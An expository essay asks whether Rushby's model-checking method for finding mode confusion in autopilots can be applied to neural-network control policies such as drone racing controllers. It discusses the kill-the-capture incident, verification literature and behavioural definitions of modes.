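# Do learned controllers have modes? Mode-confusion analysis and neural control policies

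## Mode confusion, the search for divergence, and learned controllers

Mode confusion occurs when an automated machine is in one operating mode while its operator assumes it is in another. It is best known from airline cockpits, where an autopilot has several modes for climbing, levelling off and holding an altitude, and where one turn of a wheel can have different consequences depending on which mode is active. In 1999, researchers at SRI International and NASA published a method for finding such mismatches. They wrote one model of the autopilot and another of what a pilot expects from it, and had a program search for sequences of events after which the two models disagree. The search depends on modes that engineers have designed, named and written into the software. Neural networks now fly racing drones and control robots, often without any modes written in by engineers. Researchers disagree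 about whether such a network nonetheless has something that functions as modes, so that the search would still make sense.

In the simplest sense, a mode is a set of machine behaviours that excludes the machine's other sets of behaviours. For example, an autopilot holding 34,000 feet is not also climbing at 2,000 feet per minute. In conventional flight software, the mode is also a value in memory that an engineer can read, though formal definitions differ on whether a mode has to be such a value.

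Through training and use, operators form a mental model of how the machine will behave, and they act on it. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, calls it an automation surprise when the machine behaves differently from what the mental model predicts. Some of these surprises come from mode confusion, in which the prediction fails because the operator is wrong about the mode. The captain of a DC-9 described a mild example in a February 2007 report, which the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reprinted. While cleaning the throttles and the autopilot's mode panel with a wet wipe, the first officer had knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into climb. In continuous light turbulence, the crew did not notice the slow climb at first. The altitude alerter went off at 34,250 feet, and the captain estimated the whole deviation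 at about 300 feet.

Rushby proposed writing both the autopilot and the mental model as state machines. A state machine consists of a set of states, a set of events, and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of state and event. A push-button ballpoint pen, for example, has two states, point out and point in, and a click moves it from either to the other. State machines suit autopilots and seem to suit mental models too. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) cites cognitive studies according to which state machines can represent mental models compactly, and the mental models tend to be fairly simple.

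A computer can visit every reachable state of a finite state machine, which is the basis of model checking. The analyst writes down a condition that should hold in all of these states. The program starts in the initial state, tries each event that could occur there, and repeats this from each new state until it runs out of new states or finds one that breaks the condition. If it finds a violation, it prints the steps that led there, called an error trace. Designers of hardware and communication protocols routinely use such tools on machines with tens of millions of states. To look for automation surprises, the analyst runs the machine model and the mental model side by side on the same events, and the condition to check is that they agree. Divergence analysis is a short name for this comparison and is unrelated to the divergence measures of statistics.

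### The kill-the-capture case

Rushby tried the idea on an incident that Everett Palmer of NASA reported. It was one of five altitude deviations that occurred when twenty-two airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators.

The autopilot's pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs. In VERT SPD (vertical speed) it climbs at a rate set on a dial, in IAS (indicated air speed) it climbs at whatever rate keeps the air speed constant, and in ALT HLD (altitude hold) it stays level. If a separate setting, the ALT capture, is armed, the aircraft climbs to the altitude in the control panel's window and levels off there. Otherwise, in VERT SPD or IAS, it keeps climbing. A fourth pitch mode has a confusingly similar name, ALT CAP. The autopilot enters this mode automatically when the aircraft nears the target altitude with the capture armed, and uses it to level off smoothly.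 On entering ALT CAP, the autopilot disarms the ALT capture.

The crew had just abandoned an approach and levelled off at 2,100 feet when they received clearance to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there. The captain set the altitude window to 5,000, which armed the altitude capture, and chose VERT SPD at about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he pushed the IAS button. Three seconds later the autopilot switched itself to ALT CAP, and ALT disappeared from the armed-mode window on the mode display. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This put the autopilot back into VERT SPD, now with no capture armed. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet at about that rate, and the captain remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pushed the altitude-hold button and switched off the autothrottle, and the aircraft levelled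 off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning sounded repeatedly.

His diagnosis was wrong, and it partly reveals his mental model. The capture had armed, but his own turn of the wheel had cancelled the levelling-off already under way. A teaching outline of the event, *Palmer’s Kill the Capture Event*, helps to explain the tenth of a second: the pilot looks at the instruments, including the mode display, and reaches for the wheel, and the autopilot changes mode before his hand gets there.

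Rushby's model reduces the autopilot to two variables. `pitch_mode` has four possible values, one for each pitch mode, and `capture_armed` is true or false. Six events can change them. Four are pilot actions: selecting IAS, VERT SPD or ALT HLD, and pressing the ALT capture button, which alternately arms and disarms capture. The other two occur when the aircraft nears the target altitude and when it reaches it. The model omits speeds, climb rates and the altitude itself.

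The mental model is even smaller. Rushby supposes a pilot who thinks the pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs and the capture determines whether the climb has a limit. The pilot expects the capture, once armed, to stay armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot disarms it. This model needs only one true-or-false variable, `ideal_capture`. Pressing the capture button flips it, reaching the altitude clears it, and coming near the altitude does not change it.

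Between the two models stands a condition that has to hold in every state:

`ideal_capture` = (`capture_armed` or `pitch_mode` = `alt_cap`)

The right-hand side is true whenever the real autopilot is set to level off at the target, either because the capture is armed or because the capture manoeuvre has already begun. The condition does not require the pilot to know that ALT CAP exists. A good mental model leaves out detail, and a pilot who thinks of ALT CAP as part of a single "capture" function would never be surprised if the autopilot always behaved that way.

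Rushby gave the models to Murphi, a state-exploration program from Stanford University, which found a violation in 0.24 seconds on a computer of the time. The trace has three steps:

| Event | `pitch_mode` | `capture_armed` | Autopilot set to level off? | `ideal_capture` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | vertical speed | false | no | false |
| Pilot presses ALT capture | vertical speed | true | yes | true |
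| Aircraft comes near the altitude | altitude capture | false | yes | true |
| Pilot selects VERT SPD | vertical speed | false | no | true |

In the last row the pilot expects a levelling-off that will not happen, just as in the simulator.

The 1999 conference paper reaches the same result with diagrams, which make it easier to see why the surprise arises. The pilot's mental model has three states: altitude hold, capture active and capture not active. The autopilot has four, because "capture active" covers both capture armed and pitch mode ALT CAP. Rushby and colleagues merge these two states so that the diagrams line up. The result is an abstraction, a simpler model that keeps some of a system's distinctions and drops the rest. Two arrows with the same label now leave the merged state, because selecting vertical speed sometimes keeps the capture active and sometimes cancels it. Which one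 happens depends on whether the autopilot is in capture armed or ALT CAP, a distinction the pilot's model lacks.

Leveson and Palmer (1997), in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*, had already examined the case by hand, checking a formal description for features that tend to mislead operators, such as mode changes that no operator commands. They proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft is actually holding the altitude, and treating ALT CAP as just the control law for getting there. When Rushby put this repair into his model and ran the search again, he found a new divergence. If the pilot pressed altitude hold with the capture armed, the repaired autopilot disarmed the capture, while in the mental model it stayed armed. He changed the model so that altitude hold would suspend the capture without cancelling it. The next search found that if the pilot pressed the capture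 button a second time after ALT CAP had begun, the capture flag went off but the aircraft kept flying the capture. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the button during ALT CAP, and Murphi searched all seven reachable states without finding a disagreement.

Palmer (1999), in *Murphi busts an altitude*, built his own model with the same program, and his requirement failed on the same sequence of events that the simulator had recorded. But Rushby and Palmer both knew about the incident before they began, so finding it again is modest evidence for the approach. The divergences in the repaired design are stronger evidence, particularly the one involving altitude hold, which Leveson and Palmer had not reported from their manual examination. They had warned that their repair might upset other goals of the design. However, these divergences are in a model, and Rushby writes that he has no idea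 whether his specification accurately represents the real DC-9 or MD-88 autopilot, since his aim was to explain the approach.

### What the search gives and what it assumes

The usual alternative is to put pilots in a simulator, as the NASA study did. Rushby grants that a test pilot may resemble a line pilot more closely than a hypothetical mental model does. But simulator trials cover only some of the possible orders of events. Twenty-two crews flying for two hours each make 44 hours, and the dangerous combination in this case exists only between the start of the capture and the levelling-off. The problem appears only if a crew touches the wrong control in that interval. The search tries every order of events, including orders that no crew would happen upon in a study of any practical size. Rushby argues from experience with hardware and protocols that complete exploration of a simplified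 model usually detects more faults than partial exploration of the real system. He offers the search as a companion to trials, one that may catch some problems earlier or more cheaply.

The method is also easy to vary. Rushby modelled a forgetful pilot by adding one event that flips `ideal_capture` at arbitrary moments, and the search found numerous errors. He then gave the autopilot a light that showed whether the capture was armed, and had the modelled pilot consult it before every action. The errors that could have misled the pilot about the result of an action disappeared. He suggests using the same method to measure how demanding a design is, since a machine may be too complex for people to operate reliably if even the simplest mental model that can keep track of it needs many states.

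The models are economical largely because they leave out detail. Rushby's model deliberately allows physically absurd sequences, such as arriving at an altitude and then coming near it. A loose model allows every behaviour that a stricter one would, so if the loose model contains no disagreement, neither does the strict one. This inference works for conditions of the form "this never happens", and all the conditions Rushby checks have that form. The extra behaviours in the loose model occasionally cause false alarms, which show the analyst where to add detail.

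Everything else in the analysis depends on another omission, which is what the aircraft does within each mode. Rushby argues that studying mode confusion requires modeling only the transitions between modes. This reduces an aircraft with continuously varying speed, attitude and altitude to a machine with a few states. His models had between 7 and 14, and no run took longer than a quarter of a second. But the analyst has to know what the modes are before leaving out the rest. For an autopilot, reading the design documents is nearly enough to identify them. Degani and Heymann (2000) report in *Pilot-autopilot interaction* that logical statements make up more than 80 percent of the code in modern automatic flight control systems, and continuous equations the remainder. They consider discrete states and events a natural way to describe such systems.

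The mental model is also an assumption, since no one can observe it directly. The 1999 paper argues that a generic model is more useful for judging a design than any individual pilot's, and that it can be taken from training material or from plain requirements, such as that a button should behave like a toggle. How well a generic model fits real pilots has to be measured, and it seems to vary. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which the automation behaved unexpectedly. The proportion of complete and correct answers ranged from 19 to 86 percent depending on the scenario, so a single generic model is evidently a safer assumption for some parts of an autopilot than for others.

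The analyst also has to choose the condition that links the two models, and a bad choice will produce spurious disagreements or hide real ones. Rushby says the method does not cover a pilot who has a good mental model but fails to recall it or has too much else to attend to.

### Controllers that come from training

A controller turns information about a vehicle and its surroundings into commands for its motors or control surfaces. For a learned controller, designers choose a general mathematical form with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure sets them. Machine learning researchers call the resulting function a policy, its inputs observations, and its outputs actions.

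Flight control has several examples. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) contrasts traditional systems, which use separate modules for perception, planning and control, with networks that map sensor observations directly to flight commands. It describes an early policy that computed motor commands from the state of a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) in about seven microseconds per step. The policy could steady the drone after someone threw it upside-down at 5 metres per second.

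A more recent paper, *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026), describes the drone that won an autonomous racing competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 and beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. One part of its software estimates the drone's position and motion from a single camera and motion sensors. A small neural network receives the estimate and sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second, replacing the inner control loop that conventional drones have between the guidance and the motors. The team trained the network by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, in a simulator. A reward formula, whose terms differed from one network to another, scored factors such as progress along the track and collisions, and the training algorithm adjusted the network's weights to raise the score. Throughout training, the team randomly varied the simulated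 drone's physical properties so that the network would still work on a real drone.

Such a network has a simple structure. *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) describes a closely related racing policy. The policy takes twenty numbers as input: the drone's position, velocity and orientation relative to the next gate, its rates of rotation, the speeds of its four motors, and the position and orientation of the gate after that. These pass through three layers of 64 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A last layer combines the results into four motor commands. With one constant per unit, the network has 9,924 adjustable weights and constants.

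None of the network's 9,924 parameters is a mode. The code has no counterpart to `pitch_mode` and no statement of the form "if the capture is armed, then". The network is feedforward and keeps no state from one step to the next, so its commands depend only on the current observations. The same network flies quadcopters with 3-inch and 5-inch propellers, although its observations don't include the size of the aircraft. An engineer writing the controller by hand might well have used two sets of settings and a switch between them.

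Machine-learning researchers call a policy "multimodal" when its probability distribution over actions has several peaks. These peaks are modes in the statistical sense and need not correspond to operating modes.

An observer sees the behaviour of a closed loop formed by the policy, the drone and its surroundings. The policy's commands turn the motors, the drone moves, the sensors register the new situation, and the policy responds to it (2 milliseconds later, in MonoRace). When people predict what a drone will do, they are predicting the behaviour of this loop, and they usually have no opinion about the policy network itself.

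### Modes in continuous motion

A system that moves this way can still have modes. The hybrid automaton is a standard model in control theory for systems that move continuously and also switch. Henzinger (1996), in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, defines it as a graph whose nodes are control modes and whose edges are switches between them. Each mode has a flow condition, which determines how the continuous quantities change while the system is in that mode, and an invariant condition, which must stay true for the system to remain there. Each switch has a jump condition, which limits when the switch may occur and what it does to the continuous quantities.

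His first example is a thermostat. The only continuous quantity is the temperature *x*, which starts at 20 degrees with the heater off. The temperature follows d*x*/d*t* = −0.1*x* in the mode Off, so the room cools, and d*x*/d*t* = 5 − 0.1*x* in the mode On, so the room warms. The heater may come on once the temperature is below 19 degrees and must come on when it reaches 18. It may go off once the temperature is above 21 degrees and must go off when it reaches 22.

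Someone who reads 20 degrees on the wall also needs to know the mode to predict what will happen next, because the temperature falls by 2 degrees per unit of time if the heater is off and rises by 3 if it is on. Pilots need to know the mode for much the same reason. Two aircraft can pass 4,900 feet at the same speed and rate of climb, and one will level off while the other will not. An autopilot fits Henzinger's definition well, with a control law for each pitch mode and conditions on altitude for the automatic switches. Rushby's model is roughly the graph of that automaton without the equations.

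The MonoRace drone also has a switch of this kind, but outside the network. Violent manoeuvres can produce accelerations beyond the range of its accelerometer. When the measured acceleration differs by more than 22 metres per second squared from the one predicted by a model of the drone, the software that estimates the drone's motion uses the prediction instead. Bahnam and colleagues wrote that rule and its threshold, so anybody could easily turn it into a two-state machine, but the network that receives the estimate has no written rule to convert.

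What should an analyst write down on the machine's side of the comparison when the machine is a trained network? An automation surprise does not require modes, since a person can have one by expecting a drone to slow down before a pair of gates and seeing it speed up. Diagnosing mode confusion does require them, because the diagnosis is that the machine was in one mode and the person assumed another. Rushby's search also requires them, because it is fast and exhaustive as a result of replacing everything continuous with modes. A substitute for modes would have to be discrete and few enough in number to search. It would also have to help an observer predict what the machine will do next, as On and Off do for the thermostat.

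Three things could count as modes in a learned controller. The first is a region of the network's input space. A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into regions, and within each region the same units are active and the output is an affine function of the input, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. This division is exact, but it depends on the choice of ReLU. The two fastest MonoRace networks use tanh, a smooth function, and have no such regions. The second is a cluster found in recordings. An algorithm groups stretches of flight, or patterns of activity inside the network, by measured similarity, and the analyst treats each group as a mode. The third is an operating regime, a pattern of motion that the closed loop settles into and keeps under small disturbances, as a walking robot keeps its gait. A regime depends on the vehicle and its surroundings as much as on the network, so the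 same weights could produce different regimes on a 3-inch and a 5-inch quadcopter.

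## The case that the method cannot transfer

Regions, clusters and operating regimes would each have to stand in for something that an autopilot has from the start. A sceptic can argue that no stand-in will do, because Rushby's search relies on several features of autopilots that trained networks lack. Nobody seems to have published this argument whole. Its premises have separate sources, and put together they run as follows:

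1. The search visits every state of the machine, so the machine needs a finite list of states that a computer can get through.
2. The list is short only because the analyst models the transitions between modes and omits what the aircraft does within each mode. A network without mode logic offers no such cut.
3. An autopilot's modes have names that designers, displays and manuals share, so the analyst can write the machine model and the mental model in one vocabulary. Nothing in a trained network has such a name.
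4. An autopilot's mode logic is fixed and documented. Each retraining gives a network new weights, and an analysis of the old ones may no longer hold.
5. Therefore, divergence analysis cannot transfer to learned controllers.

The usual reason for modelling autopilots as finite automata is that their behaviour is "known, discrete and deterministic" (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2014, *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*). A feedforward network with fixed weights is also deterministic, since the same observations always produce the same output. It is not discrete, because its commands vary continuously with its inputs. Whether it is known depends on what "known" means. An engineer can print all 9,924 parameters of the racing network, but she can't tell from them when the drone will brake.

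### What verification researchers say

Rushby himself is among the named authors who come closest to the sceptic's position. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies the classical principles for assuring critical systems to machine learning. Those principles demand a level of understanding that Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for learned systems. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains why. The people who build and evaluate a critical system must understand almost completely how it works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. But training arrives at a network's weights by experiment, the result is opaque, and tests cover only a fraction of the possible inputs. Formal methods can verify low-dimensional networks, but not the large ones that interest Bloomfield and Rushby,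 which also lack a formal specification to verify them against. They call this the dependability perspective, and they also see merit in a rival view, that analysis and testing can provide some assurance for learned components.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017), an older paper, describes the obstacles more systematically. It starts from the three inputs a verification tool needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to check. Engineers know a C program or a circuit precisely, so they can model it mostly by leaving out irrelevant detail. A deep network with nonlinear components and thousands of parameters is hard to model even after training has stopped. The environment may be harder still, since it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter for a car in rush-hour traffic. The property can also be a problem,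 because nobody knows how to write a formal specification for a module that distinguishes people from other objects.

Others agree on most of this. The workshop report *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) warns that learning may create "excessively complex artifacts" and calls the lack of clear requirements a significant bottleneck for verification. Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018), in *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, think it unrealistic to expect that all parts of an autonomous system will ever be verified. They consider this far harder than proving that every component of a modern microprocessor meets its specification, and they expect more from runtime monitoring. The gap remained in 2026, when the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* described the formal verification of high-dimensional driving policies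 as much less developed than benchmark testing.

However, this work is mainly concerned with showing that a system is safe, and Rushby's aim is more modest. He describes his method as refutation rather than verification, meaning that he looks for surprises and does not try to prove their absence. An incomplete search can still find real surprises, but finding none is much weaker evidence of their absence than it would be after a complete search.

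The missing specification is also less of a problem here than it looks, because in divergence analysis the mental model serves as the specification. The analyst only has to state what a person expects the vehicle to do, not what the network ought to compute. Seshia and colleagues recommend much the same approach for verification in general. They would specify the behaviour of the whole system, for example that a car keeps a minimum distance from every object, without referring to the learned component.

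### What any comparison needs

The four premises can be judged against the minimum needed to compare a machine with a mental model. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) works out this minimum for systems that a person and an automatic component control together, and applies it to a wheelchair robot. The paper treats the machine as a black box, since that is how its user sees it. It describes the machine's required behaviour entirely in terms of observable events and their history, without reference to internal states, and allows the number of states to be infinite. The comparison does require general agreement on what the events are, and it assumes that an analyst can write down a mental model with at least some resemblance to the ones people have.

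That last assumption is hard to meet. The *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) still lists extracting an accurate mental model from an operator as a challenge. But the assumption is no easier to meet for an autopilot, so the sceptic cannot use this difficulty as an argument against neural networks in particular.

By this standard, a trained policy qualifies for some kind of divergence analysis. An engineer can run the policy in a simulator from many starting positions and record each time the drone does something that the mental model rules out. This is ordinary testing with an unusual pass criterion, and it has the weakness Rushby found in simulator trials: it covers a small part of what could happen. The sceptic's conclusion is therefore too strong. A better version would be that the quick, exhaustive search cannot transfer, and the premises have to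 be judged against that claim too.

### Finite states and the place to cut

Rushby raised the objection about finite states against his own method in a 2002 paper, conceding that descriptions of real systems often have infinitely many states, or too many to search, for instance when the state includes numeric quantities. An autopilot has this problem because its state includes altitudes and speeds. Rushby's answer is abstraction. To examine what happens at a capture altitude, the analyst only has to record whether the aircraft is at or near that altitude, not its exact altitude.

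The same trick will always produce a finite list for a neural network, but the list may be useless. The racing policy has twenty inputs. If the analyst divides the range of each input into ten intervals, there are 10<sup>20</sup> combinations, or cells, far more than the tens of millions of states that tools like Murphi handle routinely. Two intervals per input give about a million cells, which those tools can handle, but each cell then covers a wide range of situations. If the drone climbs from some points in a cell and dives from others, the abstract model has to allow both, and after a few steps it allows nearly anything. A search would then report disagreements everywhere. Seshia and colleagues expect loose models of traffic to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice. A loose model was enough for Rushby because it contained the few distinctions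 that mattered.

A verifier can also cover infinitely many cases without listing any states. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) describes small networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. The researchers took two frames from the same camera position under different conditions and considered every blend between them, so a single number represented the strength of the disturbance. A verifier bounded the persistent steering error for the whole range at once. It correctly predicted every outcome on the highway route and flagged possible failures at points that nobody had tested by driving. By the paper's estimate, a few minutes of verification cover more conditions than a test programme could drive in its lifetime.

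This result counts against the premise that exhaustive analysis needs a finite list of states, but only for small networks and one kind of disturbance at a time. The researchers first had to define the range of conditions mathematically, and an even blend of a clear frame and a foggy one may not match what a camera would record in light fog. Their verifier also measured steering error and did not compare the car's behavior with what anyone expected it to do.

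Rushby's kind of search needs a finite list of states, which is easy to get. It is harder to get a finite list that keeps the right distinctions, so the argument depends mainly on the second premise. The autopilot's designers had already drawn those distinctions. The pitch mode changes near the target altitude because somebody wrote a rule that makes it change there, and the analyst can copy the rule. A network has no such rule to copy. An analyst who treated the whole policy as a single mode and, like Rushby, left out the behaviour within modes would have one state and no transitions. The search would finish at once and find nothing, because the analyst would have left out everything worth knowing about the drone.

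Even in cockpits, a model that contains only mode transitions can miss some mode confusion. In the Flight Safety Foundation article, mode confusion also includes a crew's incomplete understanding of how the automation behaves in certain modes, and such a model leaves that behaviour out. A controller without modes has no mode transitions, so every surprise would concern how it behaves.

Nobody wrote mode transitions into the network, but its behaviour may still have natural divisions. A sceptic who wants to rule out the low-effort search needs to show that it doesn't, and none of the authors quoted above argues this. Bloomfield and Rushby call trained networks opaque, which describes what people can work out from the weights. An opaque controller could still produce behaviour that falls into a few distinct kinds.

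### Common names

Mode-confusion analysis compares the automation with the operator's mental model, and mode names matter most for the mental model. *Modeling the Human in Human Factors* (Rushby, 2001) lists the materials for a generic mental model: the positions of switches and dials, the lamps and displays, the operators' manual, and the expectation that transitions will follow a fairly simple and regular pattern. Apart from that expectation, almost none of these are available for an autonomous racing drone, which has no mode display and whose buttons nobody presses in flight. Four of the six events in Rushby's autopilot model were pilot actions. A fully autonomous policy removes these, leaving only the actions of the drone and events in its surroundings.

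Pizziol and colleagues looked for conflicts between an autopilot's actual state and the state the pilot takes it to be in. They modelled the autopilot as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places, and used one token for each of the two. Both tokens use the same list of states, such as climb, descent and level off. Without a common list, the analysts could not have placed the pilot's token. The analysis identified three automatic changes that move the autopilot's token and leave the pilot's behind. Ten pilots then flew a simulator scenario with all three conflicts. Eight failed to notice one of them, which led to a potential collision with another aircraft. Everyone noticed the other two, but three pilots mishandled one, and only one pilot said he had understood what the autopilot was doing in the other.

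Names don't prevent mode confusion, but they make it possible to say in one sentence what went wrong and to put that sentence in a training manual. In the Airbus A320 crash near Strasbourg in 1992, which killed 87 people, the two modes involved were called "vertical speed" and "flight path angle". According to Bredereke and Lankenau, the crew wanted to descend at 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute, but the "3.3" on the display meant 3,300 feet per minute.

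A bare comparison requires only agreement on events. For a drone, some events are easy to agree on, such as passing a gate or hitting one. Others need a convention, such as how much deceleration counts as slowing down, and a different threshold will produce different surprises. The premise about names therefore makes the comparison harder to set up but doesn't rule it out. Explaining a surprise as mode confusion does require names, although the analyst could supply them afterwards.

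In *The States and Modes debate*, an exchange on a system-safety mailing list, Chambers (2026) wanted to get rid of the word "mode". Peter Ladkin replied that modes are essential when talking about autopilots. Chambers answered that what industry calls a mode is structurally identical to a state, which he would define by its attributes, invariants and relationships. If Chambers is right, a mode doesn't need a name, and an unnamed pattern in a drone's behaviour could qualify as one just as ALT CAP does.

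### Retraining and repair

The premise about retraining concerns how long a result remains valid. Topcu and colleagues find that assurance depends on its context and is never achieved once and for all. Seshia and colleagues conclude that verification of a system that keeps learning must either anticipate future changes in the learner or run again as the changes come in. Neither point rules out analyzing a network while its weights are fixed. Manufacturers revise conventional software too, and an analysis that takes a quarter of a second is easy to repeat.

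Part of the analysis may still be usable after retraining. Rushby suggests checking a mental model of one aircraft, such as the A320, against another aircraft, such as the A340, to find what pilots need to relearn when they switch. The same could work for two versions of a network. The analyst would keep the mental model, replace the machine model, and look for new disagreements. How much work this takes depends on how the machine model was made. If an expert spent months building it by hand, each retraining requires a lot of new work, but if a program extracted it from the network, retraining requires little more than computer time.

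Repair is a more serious difficulty, which the usual argument about fixed and changing weights tends to hide. When Murphi found a disagreement in the altitude-capture model, Rushby changed a line or two and searched again. One repair introduced a new disagreement, which only the next search revealed, but he could then see which rule was responsible and change that rule alone. An engineer working on a learned controller can change the reward or the training conditions and retrain it, but she cannot edit the rule that caused the surprise, because no single rule did. The retrained network may also behave differently in situations unrelated to the original problem. Divergence analysis would still find surprises in such a controller, but it would be much less useful as a design tool.

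### Whether a neural policy admits a mental model

Rushby writes in the 2001 paper that most automation surprises in the literature come from a design so poor that "no plausible mental model can represent it accurately", rather than from an operator's particular mistaken model. This seems to strengthen the sceptic's case. A trained network could be the extreme case, since nobody designed its behaviour for people to understand.

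Rushby's evidence comes from the autopilots of the MD-88, the A320 and the 737, whose behaviour, he reports, depended on state transitions that were invisible at the user interface. The racing network keeps no memory, so it has no hidden internal state and does not literally have this defect. But a person on the ground cannot read twenty changing numbers, and a small difference in speed or orientation might decide what the drone does next. Networks that keep a memory from one step to the next could surprise people both through hidden state and through sensitivity to small differences in input.

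A mental model can be plausible without being complete. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) points out that an operator's knowledge of any complex system of typical size is incomplete, because the system has too many potential behaviours for anyone to know. A short description is enough if it gets the important predictions right. A spectator who expects a racing drone to fly through the gates in order has a very short description, and it is correct on every lap the drone completes, but the spectator may have no idea whether the drone will take the next gate high or low. Rushby's remark could thus be true of a neural policy for some predictions and false for others, and a safety pilot near the track needs different predictions from a spectator in the stands.

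If no plausible mental model existed for the predictions someone needs, divergence analysis would still work. It would find a disagreement between the machine and every mental model the analyst proposed, and Rushby would count that as a fault in the design. In his 2001 procedure, the analyst starts with a detailed mental model and simplifies it in the ways that, according to the psychologist Denis Javaux, experience simplifies real ones. People forget transitions they rarely meet and merge rules that resemble each other. If the simplified model no longer fits the machine, the procedure requires a change to the machine.

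A verdict of "disagrees" might apply to every learned controller and so fail to distinguish better ones from worse ones. Rushby required his models to agree with the system without exception, which is reasonable for a capture that is either on or off. But people watching a drone can tolerate a model that is occasionally wrong about a turn. An analyst would have to decide how often the model may be wrong, and about what, before using the number of states in the simplest adequate model to measure how hard the drone is to predict.

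## The reply that a mode is a pattern of future behaviour

Several researchers on mode confusion have defined a mode by what the machine does, without requiring a variable, a rule or anything else inside it. By that definition, a trained network could have modes just as an autopilot can. The sceptic concludes that a network has none by assuming that modes are something engineers write into a controller.

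### Modes seen from outside

In the simplest sense, a "mode" is a set of behaviours that excludes the machine's other sets of behaviours, and this definition can be applied without looking inside the machine. Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, attribute it to the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson and her colleagues. Leveson's group takes a black-box view, describing a machine only by its observable inputs and outputs. A white-box view also uses the machine's internal states.

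The group treats the operator's side in the same way. In *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues model the behaviour that the user expects of the automation, and do not try to model human cognition. Their example is a flight management system based on the MD-11 airliner's, with many details invented. If the aircraft is still above the speed limit when it is 750 feet above the altitude where the limit applies, the system stops the descent until the airspeed is three knots below the limit. This is the system's "Descent Path Overspeed" mode. The mode display doesn't change when it begins, but anyone with an altimeter and an airspeed indicator could work out when the aircraft enters and leaves it.

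The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby defined a mode as a mathematical function that maps commands to their meanings within the system. In a word processor, for example, typing a letter either inserts it or overwrites the next one, depending on the mode. This definition can also be applied without looking inside the system, but it fits autonomous vehicles badly. An autonomous racing drone receives no commands in flight, so there are no commands whose meaning could vary. Bredereke and Lankenau point out that Thimbleby considers only the human and the machine. They include the physical environment as a third party, so their definition also covers events that nobody commands.

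Asaf Degani and colleagues define a mode as a machine configuration that corresponds to a unique behaviour, where "configuration" refers to the inside of the machine. Bredereke and Lankenau compared eight treatments of the subject with their own and concluded that everyone agreed about what a mode is, except that Degani and Heymann alone took a white-box view. Their conclusion deserves some caution, because they were checking their own definition and several of the eight treatments do not define a mode explicitly. In Rushby's case, agreement means only that they saw no contradiction. In *On Preventing Telephony Feature Interactions which are Shared-Control Mode Confusions*, Bredereke concedes that some human-factors researchers will disagree with the definitions. Still, the comparison shows that a behavioural reading of "mode" was common long before anyone needed it for neural networks.

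The white-box view is also less strict in practice than in principle. In *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000) assume that the machine's behaviour is given, that an analyst can model it formally, and that each internal state has exactly one response to every action or signal. They describe a mode as an aircraft activity that is "fully defined in the autopilot", a description that fits no activity of a trained network. But they obtained the data for their diagram from extensive flight simulations, with engineering help from the manufacturer. They also departed from the official list of modes by splitting the autopilot's Vertical Speed mode in two, because it responded differently depending on whether the climb had a target altitude.

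### What a machine can do and what it can refuse

"A set of behaviours" is too vague for a computer to check. Bredereke and Lankenau make it precise with CSP (communicating sequential processes), a notation that describes a system by the events it takes part in. An event is anything relevant that happens in the environment, including the user's actions. A trace is a sequence of events that the system can perform.

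Traces do not capture every surprise. Bredereke and Lankenau mention a telephone, which must give either an alert tone or a busy tone after the user dials a number. Suppose the phone is dead and gives neither. Its longest trace is "dial". A working phone also has this trace, since there is a moment before the tone starts, so comparing traces would not reveal the fault. The user would still be surprised, because the required tone never came.

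For this reason the definition also records refusals. A refusal set is a set of events that the system may block after a given trace. A failure, written (*s*, *X*), is a trace *s* together with a refusal set *X*; the term does not imply that anything has broken. After dialling, a working phone may refuse the alert tone if the line is busy, or the busy tone if the line is free, but it never refuses both. The dead phone has the additional failure (dial, {alert tone, busy tone}), which distinguishes it from the working phone.

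A system *P* refines a system *S* in the failures model if

traces(*P*) ⊆ traces(*S*) and failures(*P*) ⊆ failures(*S*).

This means *P* does only what *S* allows, and refuses only what *S* allows it to refuse. If *P* is the machine and *S* is the user's mental model, the machine can't surprise the user.

This relation, called failures refinement, is one-directional. Leveson's group, Degani and Heymann, and Bettina Buth, who first used it for mode confusion, all require the two models to be equivalent. Bredereke and Lankenau think this is stricter than necessary, because a caller who knows that one of two tones will follow, but not which, won't be surprised by either. They suspect that other researchers required equivalence because only one model checker, FDR, could check failures refinement.

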